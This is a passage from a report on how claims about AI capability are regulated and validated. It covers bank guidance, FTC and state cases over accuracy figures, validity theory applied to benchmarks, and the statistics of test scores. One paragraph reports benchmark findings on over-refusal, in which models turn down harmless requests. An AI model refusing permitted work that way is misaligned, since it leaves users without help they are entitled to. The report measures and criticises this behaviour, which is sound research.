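On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of its substance. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, has the same three parts and involves effective challenge. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about its limitations and restricting its use or watching it more closely.

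The agencies are less strict about how banks organise the work. They write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the structure of the risk department. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank can still face consequences if poor management of its models leads it to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

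The biggest change for capability claims is in a footnote to the definition of "model". The agencies write that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". Other kinds of AI remain covered. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine what controls it needs for the excluded systems.

This document therefore gives a large bank detailed guidance on validating a 20-year-old statistical technique for scoring loan applications, but none on validating an assistant that explains loan terms to customers. One argument for the exclusion is that the guidance defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a bank can compare an estimated default rate with the actual one. An assistant's explanation of a loan has no single outcome to compare it with. SR 11-7 used a similar definition,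 so it was never well suited to systems that write text.

But novelty is also a reason to check carefully, and much of the guidance would carry over easily. The agencies say that a bank may not get a vendor's code, data or methods, but should still understand how the product works, validate it, and monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for purpose. That is good advice for the insurer too, although the guidance doesn't apply to insurers. The exclusion may not last, since KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

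### Evidence behind advertising claims

Consumer law covers claims about products of any category. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) holds that a seller who makes an objective claim about a product implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim, and it must have that evidence before making the claim. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of support, such as "98% in independent tests", the seller must have at least that much. Otherwise, under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of the tests and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

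The FTC applied this to an AI accuracy figure in 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool was right only 53% of the time in independent testing on general-purpose content. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time. Workado had also told customers that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

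The tool may have done much better on academic papers. The claim was misleading because Workado offered the tool to people checking all kinds of text, and they could infer little about the other kinds from a figure for one. The vendor's 95% has the same weakness because it came mostly from easy questions.

The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. The order also required Workado to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. It did not include a fine, but breaking an FTC order can lead to civil penalties. In FTC orders, such evidence usually means tests that qualified people have run objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as reliable. A company that met this standard would probably also satisfy the stronger reading of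 NIST's line.

US states have similar laws. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose product summarised patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that whenever it advertised such a figure, it would either disclose the figure's definition and method of calculation or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure.

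Few companies could support a figure like that. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, slightly too high for the claim, a test of 100,000 summaries would still have about a 37% chance of containing no severe hallucinations. Somebody would also have to compare each summary with the patient's record and decide which errors were severe. A company can lower its severe rate without improving the product by calling a wrong dosage "moderate", so it was sensible for the settlement to require disclosure of the definition.

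Authorities usually act only after a company has made a claim, and they can pursue only a few sellers. The FTC protects small businesses as well as individuals, but a large insurer that bought an assistant because of a false 95% claim would more likely rely on its contract. That would be easier if the contract specified the figure, the test and the consequences of missing the figure.

### The NIST framework in state law

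States can give NIST's voluntary framework legal force by rewarding companies that follow it. The best-known example was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which let a company accused of breaching it defend itself, under certain conditions, by citing its compliance with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026, as Dhiman reports, so companies that adopted the framework for this defence need another reason to keep it.

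Texas offers a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the Profile includes the line about capability claims, a court might have to decide whether a company that never tested its claims had "substantially" complied with a document that only makes suggestions. The defence covers only violations of that act, which prohibits practices such as using AI to incite self-harm, so it would not have helped Pieces with a misleading error rate.

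Some other laws refer to the frameworks even more weakly. A 2025 Montana law requires operators who let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that considers the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. The most relevant text for the insurer is a model bulletin adopted in December 2023 by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators. More than 20 states have issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for their use of AI, including systems they buy from vendors, and may rely on frameworks such as the AI RMF. A regulator examining the insurer could ask for that programme and the evidence behind it.

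In January 2025, the federal government rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but the framework stayed in place. None of these changes required companies in general to follow it. Where the framework has legal weight, it mostly helps a company show, after something has gone wrong, that it had behaved reasonably.

The table compares the four main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

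| Regime | Claim covered | Evidence required | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's accuracy for its intended purpose, as declared in the instructions for use | Tests before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance; signed reports; reasons for the choice of metrics | Usually the provider itself; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with lower limits for smaller companies |
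| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | The organisation manages its AI work to the standard | Policies, risk assessments, and records that the chosen controls operate | An outside certification body, to which ISO/IEC 42006 applies | No certificate, or its suspension or withdrawal |
| US bank guidance of April 2026 (generative and agentic AI excluded) | The model performs as expected for its business use | Review of the model's assumptions, comparison with real outcomes, and monitoring | Objective experts inside or outside the bank; supervisors oversee the bank | No criticism for non-compliance alone; possible action over unsafe practices or violations of law |
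| US advertising and consumer law | Any objective claim a seller makes about a product | A reasonable basis, held before the seller makes the claim | The FTC and state attorneys general, usually after the claim is public | Orders or settlements that restrict future claims; civil penalties for breaking an FTC order |

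## When does a test result support the claim drawn from it?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to explain why its metrics suit the system. A US advertiser needs a reasonable basis for its figures. Both have to argue from a test result to a claim. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for more than a century, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and must infer them from what people do in tests. They use "validity" to mean how well the evidence supports such an inference. AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

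### Validity in psychological testing

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, psychologists treated validity as a fixed property of a test until about 1950 and expressed it as a statistic. They considered a test valid if its scores agreed with some other measure. Early intelligence tests, for example, gained acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgements.

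This approach fails if the other measure is no better than the test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains what to do when no single outcome defines the quality a test is meant to measure. Its example is a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating doesn't need to explain the correlation. But someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address the possibility that it measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat.

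More data can help decide whether anxiety or ambition explains the scores. Suppose the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but are almost unrelated to students' social class or career plans. This pattern fits anxiety but not ambition. Such an argument depends on a web of links between abstract qualities and observable facts, which Cronbach and Meehl called a "nomological network". Without one, nobody can say which results would count for or against the claim.

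*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main ways a test can misrepresent an abstract quality. The test can be too narrow and miss part of the quality, or its scores can depend partly on something irrelevant. Both happen with AI. A test of insurance knowledge that covers only car policies is too narrow. If it also requires answers in a strict computer format, a model that gives correct answers in the wrong format will score too low. If the right answer is usually the longest option, a model that has learned to pick the longest option will score too high.

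### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turns these ideas into a procedure for AI, which the Stanford brief summarises for policymakers. An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a directly measurable criterion or an abstract construct, then states the claim explicitly and checks whether the evidence supports it.

Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It is a fairly small step to conclude that the model can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, because the two kinds of problem require overlapping techniques. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it a much larger step to conclude that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and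 olympiad scores provide little evidence about those.

The further a claim goes beyond the test result, the more evidence it needs. A test that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a smaller one. If a vendor says that its assistant "understands insurance", the insurer can ask what that means. The vendor might mean that the assistant answers ordinary customers' questions correctly, which the insurer can measure. Or it might mean that the assistant can work out how an unfamiliar policy applies to an unusual loss, which is a claim about a general ability and much harder to support.

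### Five kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity that matter most for AI.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the relevant cases. The vendor's 1,000 questions, 900 of them about payment dates and addresses, have poor content validity for an insurer whose customers mostly ask about exclusions. The insurer can check this by sorting a sample of customers' messages by topic and counting the test questions on each topic. *Measuring what Matters* gives a less obvious example, in which benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam called AIME. Because students take the exam without a calculator, its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

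Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outcome or an accepted standard. The insurer could check predictive validity by testing ten assistants and comparing their scores with customer complaints over the next six months. It could check concurrent validity by comparing the scores with marks that claims handlers gave the same assistants on the day of the test.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure. It has three components. Structural validity means that the parts of the test relate to one another as the theory of that quality predicts. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity means that they do not just reflect a different quality. A reasoning benchmark would lack discriminant validity if models' scores on it depended mainly on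 how many facts they had memorised.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds in other settings. An assistant that answers 95% of typed questions correctly may do worse on transcripts of phone calls, where customers interrupt themselves and misname their policies.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the test. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that emphasizing olympiad problems could lead developers to neglect other kinds of reasoning. Benchmarks also give companies a reason to cheat. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

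Messick distinguished harm caused by a flaw in the test from harm caused by an accurate score, and he did not want to treat consequences as a separate type of validity. His distinction is useful for capability claims. An insurer might dismiss half its staff because a sound test showed that an AI assistant could do their work. The result may be bad, but the claim that the assistant can do the work is still true. However, a score is not evidence about the product on sale if the vendor entered a special version in the test.

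Not every claim needs the same evidence. The table applies the scheme of Salaudeen and colleagues to the insurer's assistant.

| What the claim is about | Example, based on a test with 1,000 customer questions | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measured | The assistant will answer more questions of this kind correctly | Content and external validity |
| A different outcome that the insurer can measure | Customers will complain less often | Criterion validity as well |
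| An outcome for which there are no data yet | The assistant will cope with a type of policy that the insurer launches next year | Construct validity as well, because the argument depends on a general ability |
| An abstract quality | The assistant understands insurance | All five kinds, above all construct validity |

### What a high GPQA score supports

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. Stanford HAI reports that experts with PhDs get 65% of them right. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel describes a developer presenting a score of 87% as a measure of "graduate level reasoning". A user might then conclude that the model can write a research paper, or that it can help with high school homework.

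GPQA mostly supports the most modest claim, that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. The questions may still miss some topics within each science. The brief also says GPQA shows that results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, but in the paper the brief is based on, Salaudeen and colleagues write that nobody has verified this by comparing GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The paper's view seems safer.

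A high GPQA score is not enough to support the broader claim that a model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences. GPQA contains no questions on engineering or medicine, and a model that can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to produce it without one. To support the claim, a developer could test more fields, include open-ended questions, and check whether models with higher GPQA scores also do better on real graduate exams.

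A GPQA score provides little support for the claim that a model has a general ability to reason. One model might remember the product of a chemical reaction from a textbook while another works it out from basic principles, and both would get the same mark. GPQA tried to rule out simple look-up by giving non-experts access to Google, but this does not show whether a model learned the relevant facts in training. The non-experts also had limited time, which may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

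A developer making the general claim would need to test the rival explanation that GPQA mostly measures knowledge. It could check whether GPQA scores correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning tasks that need little knowledge, such as logic puzzles, than with scores on tests of pure recall. Until someone does this, a hospital that chooses a diagnostic assistant by its GPQA score is relying on two unproven assumptions, that success on multiple-choice science questions reflects scientific reasoning and that scientific reasoning carries over to diagnosis. The model might still be excellent at both, and the hospital could find out more directly by testing it on diagnoses.

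### How existing benchmarks perform

Developers who want to use a benchmark as evidence depend heavily on its designers. *Measuring what Matters* is a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They selected the articles from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easiest to obtain, and 17% used random sampling for at least some questions.

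Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and a similar share compared it with a more realistic setting. Readers need these comparisons to judge convergent and external validity. The review's better-known figure, that 53.4% of articles offered evidence of construct validity, is generous because the reviewers gave credit even when designers only suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better.

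The review is limited to what designers reported, and a benchmark may work well even if nobody has written down why. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most articles had only one expert reader. When two experts independently read the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at scores instead of documentation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the quality each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and a reasoning benchmark and a bias benchmark should agree less. The researchers excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings depended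 too much on answer formats, leaving 48.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as closely with scores on knowledge benchmarks as they did with one another. Of the four capabilities in the study, only summarisation was distinct from the others. A developer that announces high scores for both reasoning and knowledge may therefore be giving buyers roughly the same information twice.

This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Developers tend to improve many abilities at once, so a newer model may be better at both for separate reasons, just as taller children tend to know more words because they are older. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. But anyone who claims that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular still needs evidence beyond these scores.

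Model rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label were often only weakly correlated, and the correlation was frequently close to zero or negative. The benchmarks may be poor, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark would do well on another.

The way a benchmark is built also had a large effect. In a joint analysis of labels and scoring formats, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. Benchmarks that use another AI model to grade free-text answers mostly formed their own cluster. If two vendors use different kinds of grader, an insurer comparing their scores may learn more about the graders than about the assistants.

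A benchmark may not measure what its label suggests. In a typical question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, a man and a woman go to the gym together and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning benchmarks than to their scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model, so apparent evidence of fairness may largely reflect reasoning ability.

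The same method can also support a benchmark's label. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), as one would expect if excessive caution is a distinct fault. OR-Bench, one of these benchmarks, fitted the over-refusal label far better than any capability label the researchers tried.

### When two tests of validity disagree

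Some newer benchmarks are meant to represent paid professional work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything beyond general test-taking ability. He used data from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and set his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The main tests covered 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

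In his structural test, Zhu looked for factors, hidden qualities that would explain why scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together. He first removed the effect of release date, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Only one factor then met his threshold. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

In a predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Summarising the other benchmarks with three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. This small but statistically clear improvement suggests that a single overall score misses some information.

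Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which kind of test it passed. But the two results conflict less than they seem to. With only 96 configurations, a group of benchmarks had to differ a lot from the rest to count as a separate factor, while the predictive test could detect small differences. The predictive result is also fragile, since it reversed when Zhu used decision trees, a different family of statistical methods that fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so whatever the average missed was not specific to economic work.

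Both tests used only scores from the leaderboard, which matters more to a buyer. A benchmark could pass both and still be a bad guide to whether a model can do an accountant's job, as Zhu himself points out. Checking whether it is a good guide requires data from outside the leaderboard.

### Can a benchmark do without theory?

An insurer might reply that it doesn't care what a benchmark measures as long as assistants with high scores serve its customers well. Cronbach and Meehl likewise observed that an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if it predicts something the employer does care about. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on a 2007 article by Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued that too much emphasis on constructs makes people undervalue practical usefulness. If olympiad scores reliably predict how well models answer college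 algebra questions, people can use them for that purpose without first settling what reasoning is.

A flaw in a test of knowledge can make the test better at predicting how a model will perform in use. A test full of spelling mistakes is an unfair measure of what a model knows about insurance, because the score also depends on whether the model can decipher the questions. But the insurer's customers make spelling mistakes too, so the test may predict their experience better than one without mistakes would.

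A test result can support a claim about an outcome if someone has measured how that outcome varies with test scores and conditions have not changed much since. Suppose an industry body has data on 30 insurers' AI assistants. Those that scored above 70% on a puzzle test received two complaints per 1,000 conversations, and those that scored below 70% received six. An insurer could reasonably use the test to draw up a shortlist, even if nobody knew why higher scores went with fewer complaints.

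The result might not apply if the insurer wanted to use the assistant for something new. The 30 insurers' data might come entirely from home and car insurance, and so provide no evidence about how the assistant handles medical questions from travellers abroad. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about counsellors, who often have to predict how people will behave in situations that no study has covered. To extend the result, the insurer would need some reason to think the puzzles measure an ability that the new work also requires, which is a claim about a construct.

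The link between puzzle scores and complaints can also break once vendors know about it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies in light of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If vendors trained their assistants on thousands of similar puzzles, scores could rise to 90% while complaints stayed the same. Cronbach and Meehl discussed a similar problem with coaching for intelligence tests. If coaching also improves a pupil's schoolwork, the test still measures something real, but if it improves only the test score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. An insurer that didn't know why the puzzles predicted complaints would have to wait for new complaints to find out whether the assistants had improved or only their scores had.

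Some outcomes are too rare or too harmful to wait for, so a developer cannot, for example, check a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge by counting the attacks that follow each model's release. The developer has to argue from a theory of what an attacker would need to know and do, and test the parts of that theory that it safely can. Prediction alone is also not enough to support a claim about an ability itself, such as "this model can reason", because the claim covers tasks for which nobody has data.

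### What "empirically validated" should mean

NIST does not define "empirically validated", but research on validity suggests what the phrase should require. Validation always concerns a particular claim, and Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". A vendor that describes its test as validated should therefore be able to say which claim the test was validated for and with what data.

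The word "empirically" means that a good explanation is not enough without data. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "Rationalization is not construct validation." Experts who find the questions sensible can help to establish content validity, but their judgment cannot show how the scores behave. Many of the 53.4% of benchmarks that came with some justification would probably not meet this standard.

Take the insurer's test on 500 customer messages, with another AI model as the grader. To call this method empirically validated for the claim "the assistant answers our customers' questions correctly", the insurer should have at least the following evidence:

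- The topics of the 500 messages match those in a larger sample of recent messages, including the difficult ones.
- Claims handlers have checked a sample of the grader's marks, as in the earlier example.
- The method can tell good systems from bad ones. If the insurer removes the policy documents from an assistant and its score hardly changes, the test does not measure whether the assistant uses them properly.
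- The scores stay similar when the insurer changes things that should not matter, such as the order of the messages, and the insurer knows how far they fall when it changes things that do, such as typed text to phone transcripts.

More ambitious claims need more support. To claim that the assistant will reduce complaints, the insurer needs evidence that higher scores on this test have been associated with fewer complaints in the past, or a trial that measures complaints directly. Claiming that the assistant understands insurance requires defining understanding, naming the most plausible rival explanation for the scores, such as memorised phrases from common policies, and showing that the claim explains the scores better than the rival does.

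In each case, the insurer should decide beforehand which results would count against the method. If the insurer would have explained away a disagreement between the grader and the claims handlers, their agreement is weak evidence for the method. Salaudeen and colleagues, like NIST, would match the evidence required to the possible harm. They would require stringent conditions and independent replication for a claim about sorting emergency patients, but accept weaker evidence for one about puzzle games.

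An insurer that cannot do all of this can make a smaller claim. If it has checked the grader but has no data on complaints, it can state in its approval memo that the assistant correctly answered 91% of a random sample of customers' questions, without promising that customers will be happier.

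## How certain is a measured score?

Suppose the insurer draws 200 questions at random from its customers' messages, and claims handlers judge 184 of the assistant's answers correct, or 92%. The vendor claimed 95%. The vendor's claim may be false, or the insurer may have drawn a few more hard questions than usual by chance.

### How far 92% could be off

Statisticians usually express this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. (This 95% has nothing to do with the vendor's.) For a score p on n questions, a common approximation is:

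p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 88% to 96%. The vendor's figure lies inside it, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The approximation is rough for scores near 100%. More exact formulas give about 87% to 95%, which puts the vendor's figure at the upper edge.

Because of the square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. If the insurer marked 800 answers and again found 92% correct, the interval would run from about 90% to 94%, and the insurer could tell the vendor that 95% is too high for its customers.

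The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 questions cover 40 policy documents, with five questions on each. If the assistant misreads a document, it will probably get several of its five questions wrong, so the fifth question adds less information than the first. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the 200 questions give only as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 91, independent ones. The interval widens to about 86% to 98%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warns that evaluators often overlook this kind of grouping and can under- or overestimate a model's capabilities as a result.

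The insurer may want evidence that the assistant is right at least 95% of the time. To have 95% confidence in this, it needs a test of at least 59 questions, all answered correctly. An assistant that was right exactly 95% of the time would have a 0.95^59 chance of passing that test, which is just under 5%. If the assistant makes one error, the insurer needs 93 questions, and if it makes two, 124. Showing that an assistant fails less than once in 1,000 answers takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. Pieces Technologies would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support its advertised rate.

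Even an assistant that is right 98% of the time has only a 30% chance of passing the 59-question test. The test is also easy to abuse. A vendor whose assistant is right exactly 95% of the time could run the test 20 times with fresh questions and have about a 63% chance of getting at least one perfect result to advertise. The insurer should therefore agree on the number of questions with the vendor beforehand and ask how many tests the vendor has run.

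### These questions, or others like them?

So far, the 200 questions have served as a sample of what customers ask. Sometimes, though, people care only about the questions in the test. For example, a regulator might publish a list of 200 standard questions that every insurer's assistant must be able to answer. An insurer testing its assistant on that list would not have to worry that it had happened to draw unusually hard questions.

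*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Evaluators often report a single percentage without saying which they mean.

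The best estimate may be 92% for both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the margins of error differ. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Generalised accuracy is uncertain for that reason and because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

Suppose the assistant always gets 176 of the 200 questions right, always gets eight wrong, and gets the other 16 right half the time. After one run, the interval is about 90% to 94% for benchmark accuracy and about 88% to 96% for generalised accuracy. If the insurer runs every question ten times, it will know the benchmark accuracy to within a percentage point, but the interval for generalised accuracy will only narrow to about 89% to 95%. Further runs will hardly narrow it more, so the insurer would need to add new questions.

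According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the usual formula gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar questions beyond the benchmark) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer whose model beats a rival's on GPQA may therefore be right that it is better on those questions but lack good evidence that it would do better on a new set of science questions.

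The insurer needs generalised accuracy, since next year's customers won't send the same 200 messages. But an interval for generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the test. The vendor's own result, 950 out of 1,000, has a narrow interval of about 94% to 96%, but it applies to customers who ask mostly about payment dates and addresses. The interval also doesn't show whether the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the right thing.

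### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

An assistant with an ability of 3 would have a 95% chance of answering a question at difficulty 0, a 73% chance at difficulty 2 and a 27% chance at difficulty 4. The technique is called "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. An evaluator can add another random term for groups, such as the insurer's 40 policy documents. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same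 approach in weapons testing, where a system may perform better on some days than others and testers want conclusions that hold beyond the days they observed.

NIST's researchers tried the technique on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions about, for example, how difficulty varies across questions, and disappears if those assumptions are badly wrong. Evaluators can check some of them against the data.

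The analysis also revealed patterns that an average score does not show. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different things are hard for people and models, or because the labels are wrong.

On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again, and their failures were concentrated in particular questions. On the logic problems, they more often got the same question right one time and wrong the next. An insurer could send staff the questions its assistant consistently fails, but it would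 be harder to know which questions to send if the failures varied between attempts.

None of these statistical methods is new, and the talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* points out that generalised linear models are more than 50 years old. It describes Anthropic's 2024 paper on adding error bars to evaluations, which gives formulas for standard errors, as "not wrong statistically, but very myopic". For an insurer with one assistant and 200 questions, though, the simple formula with a correction for groups is probably good enough. A mixed model is more useful when many AI models have answered the same questions.

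### Running the same question again

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Setting its "temperature" (how randomly it chooses words) to zero does not fully prevent this. One reason is that providers process requests in batches, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The network recommends running each question several times and documenting the number of runs.

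Evaluators then have to choose how to combine the runs. Suppose an assistant has a 70% chance of completing any task, and an evaluator runs each task five times. The assistant will score 99.8% if one success in five is enough, 70% if the evaluator averages the runs, and 17% if all five have to succeed. Counting any success makes sense for a programmer who can check each attempt and discard the failures. An insurance customer gets one answer and usually can't check it, so the insurer should care about the average and how often all five runs agree.

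Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests in which researchers ran 14 models five times per task. Two models with the same accuracy could differ greatly in consistency. From early 2024 to late 2025, newer models became steadily more accurate, but their overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict their own failures, improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and developers have since released much stronger models. A buyer still shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is more consistent.

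### Small errors in long tasks

Error rates matter more when the assistant acts as an agent on tasks with many steps. To process a claim, it might need to find the policy, check the date of the loss, request photographs, calculate the payment and update the customer's record. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the result, the agent will complete 82% of tasks with 20 steps and 61% of tasks with 50. To complete 95% of the 50-step tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

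This calculation is too pessimistic if the agent corrects some of its mistakes. An agent that repairs four out of five errors would complete about 90% of the 50-step tasks with the same 99% success rate per step. The calculation could also be too optimistic, for example if the insurer measured the 99% on separate steps with clean inputs, while in a real task the agent works from its own earlier output.

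The insurer can avoid these assumptions by testing whole tasks. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate per step takes about 3,000 steps without a failure. Testing 59 tasks of 50 steps each takes almost as many. If all 59 succeed, the insurer has direct evidence that the agent completes at least 95% of such tasks.

### Graders that make mistakes

If another AI model marks the answers, its mistakes can shift the score as well as make it less certain. Suppose the 92% came from the grader described earlier, which passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. The assistant's true accuracy would then be about 84%. In general, if the grader passes a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, an evaluator can correct a measured score m as follows:

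true accuracy = (m − f) / (s − f)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. The claims handlers found only about 20 wrong answers among the 200 they checked, and the grader had passed ten of them, so f could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Over that range, the corrected score falls from 89% to about 72%. The insurer could estimate f better by testing the grader on more answers already known to be wrong.

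The international network recommends the same kind of check, and suggests combining human and AI marks with a technique called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the insurer has the grader mark a large number of answers, then corrects the average by the difference between the grader's marks and the humans' on a smaller sample. In the earlier example, the handlers passed 180 of the 200 answers and the grader passed 190, so the grader's pass rate was five percentage points too high. If the grader passes 95% of another 2,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 90%, give or take about 3.2 points. The handlers' marks alone would give 90%, give or take 4.2 points. Marking the extra answers with this grader therefore narrows the margin of error a little, and a better grader would narrow it more.

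Answer keys contain mistakes too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. An agent that correctly solved a task and said it was confident could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When they used only tasks without known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

### Questions the model has already seen

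Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose the assistant had seen 100 of the insurer's 200 questions, with answers, and got them all right. If it also got 84 of the other 100 right, its total would be 184, or 92%. New customers would get correct answers about 84% of the time, which is below the interval of 88% to 96%. Adding more questions from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

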